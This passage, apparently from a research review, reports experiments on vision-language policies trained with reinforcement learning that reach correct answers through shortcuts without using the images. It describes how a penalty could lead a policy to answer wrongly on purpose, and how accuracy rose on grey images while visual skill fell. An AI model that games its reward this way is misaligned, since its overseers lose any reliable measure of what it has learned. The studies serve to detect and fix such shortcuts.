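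Xu then penalised correct answers that stayed the same after the shuffle. This lowered the share to 67% with a moderate penalty and 48% with a strong one, but accuracy fell from 82% to 61% and 55%, respectively. Xu suggests that the lost accuracy had come from the shortcut. However, the policy could also have learned to answer wrongly, because even under the moderate penalty a correct answer that stays the same earns 0 points, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. Xu tested no other model sizes and describes doing so as the most important next step.

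In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained 3B and 7B Qwen2.5-VL policies on geometry problems with either the real diagrams or plain grey images, then tested them all with the real diagrams. At 3B, accuracy was 17.5% before training. Training with diagrams raised it by 23.8 percentage points, and training with grey images raised it by 12.5, about half as much. At 7B, the gain from grey images was 78% of the gain from diagrams, with a margin of error from 64% to 92%.

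On this measure, the larger policy could achieve a larger share of its improvement without seeing the images. This goes against the trend in Yao and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't show that the larger policy used images less. When Ye and colleagues tested whether the policies could find a named point in a plot and read its coordinate, training with real diagrams improved the 7B policy by 3.5 points. The 3B policy's gain of 1.8 points was too small to distinguish from zero.

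Longer training made the 3B policy worse at finding and reading points in diagrams. In two 400-step runs with real diagrams, its score on this skill fell from 45.5% to about 41%, while its accuracy on geometry problems rose to 43.6% and 45.3%. The reward was for correct answers and had no obvious flaw, yet the policy lost some of the visual skill that those answers were supposed to require.

Ye and colleagues got better results by changing the questions and keeping the same kind of reward. They generated pairs of plots with the same question, such as "What is the x-coordinate of the lowest point?", and usually moved a point so that the answer changed. A policy can't reliably answer such questions without looking at the plot. After 100 training steps, a 7B policy's accuracy on new, more crowded plots had risen from 42.5% to 87.5%. In a comparison after 30 steps, training on grey images produced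 almost none of the gain.
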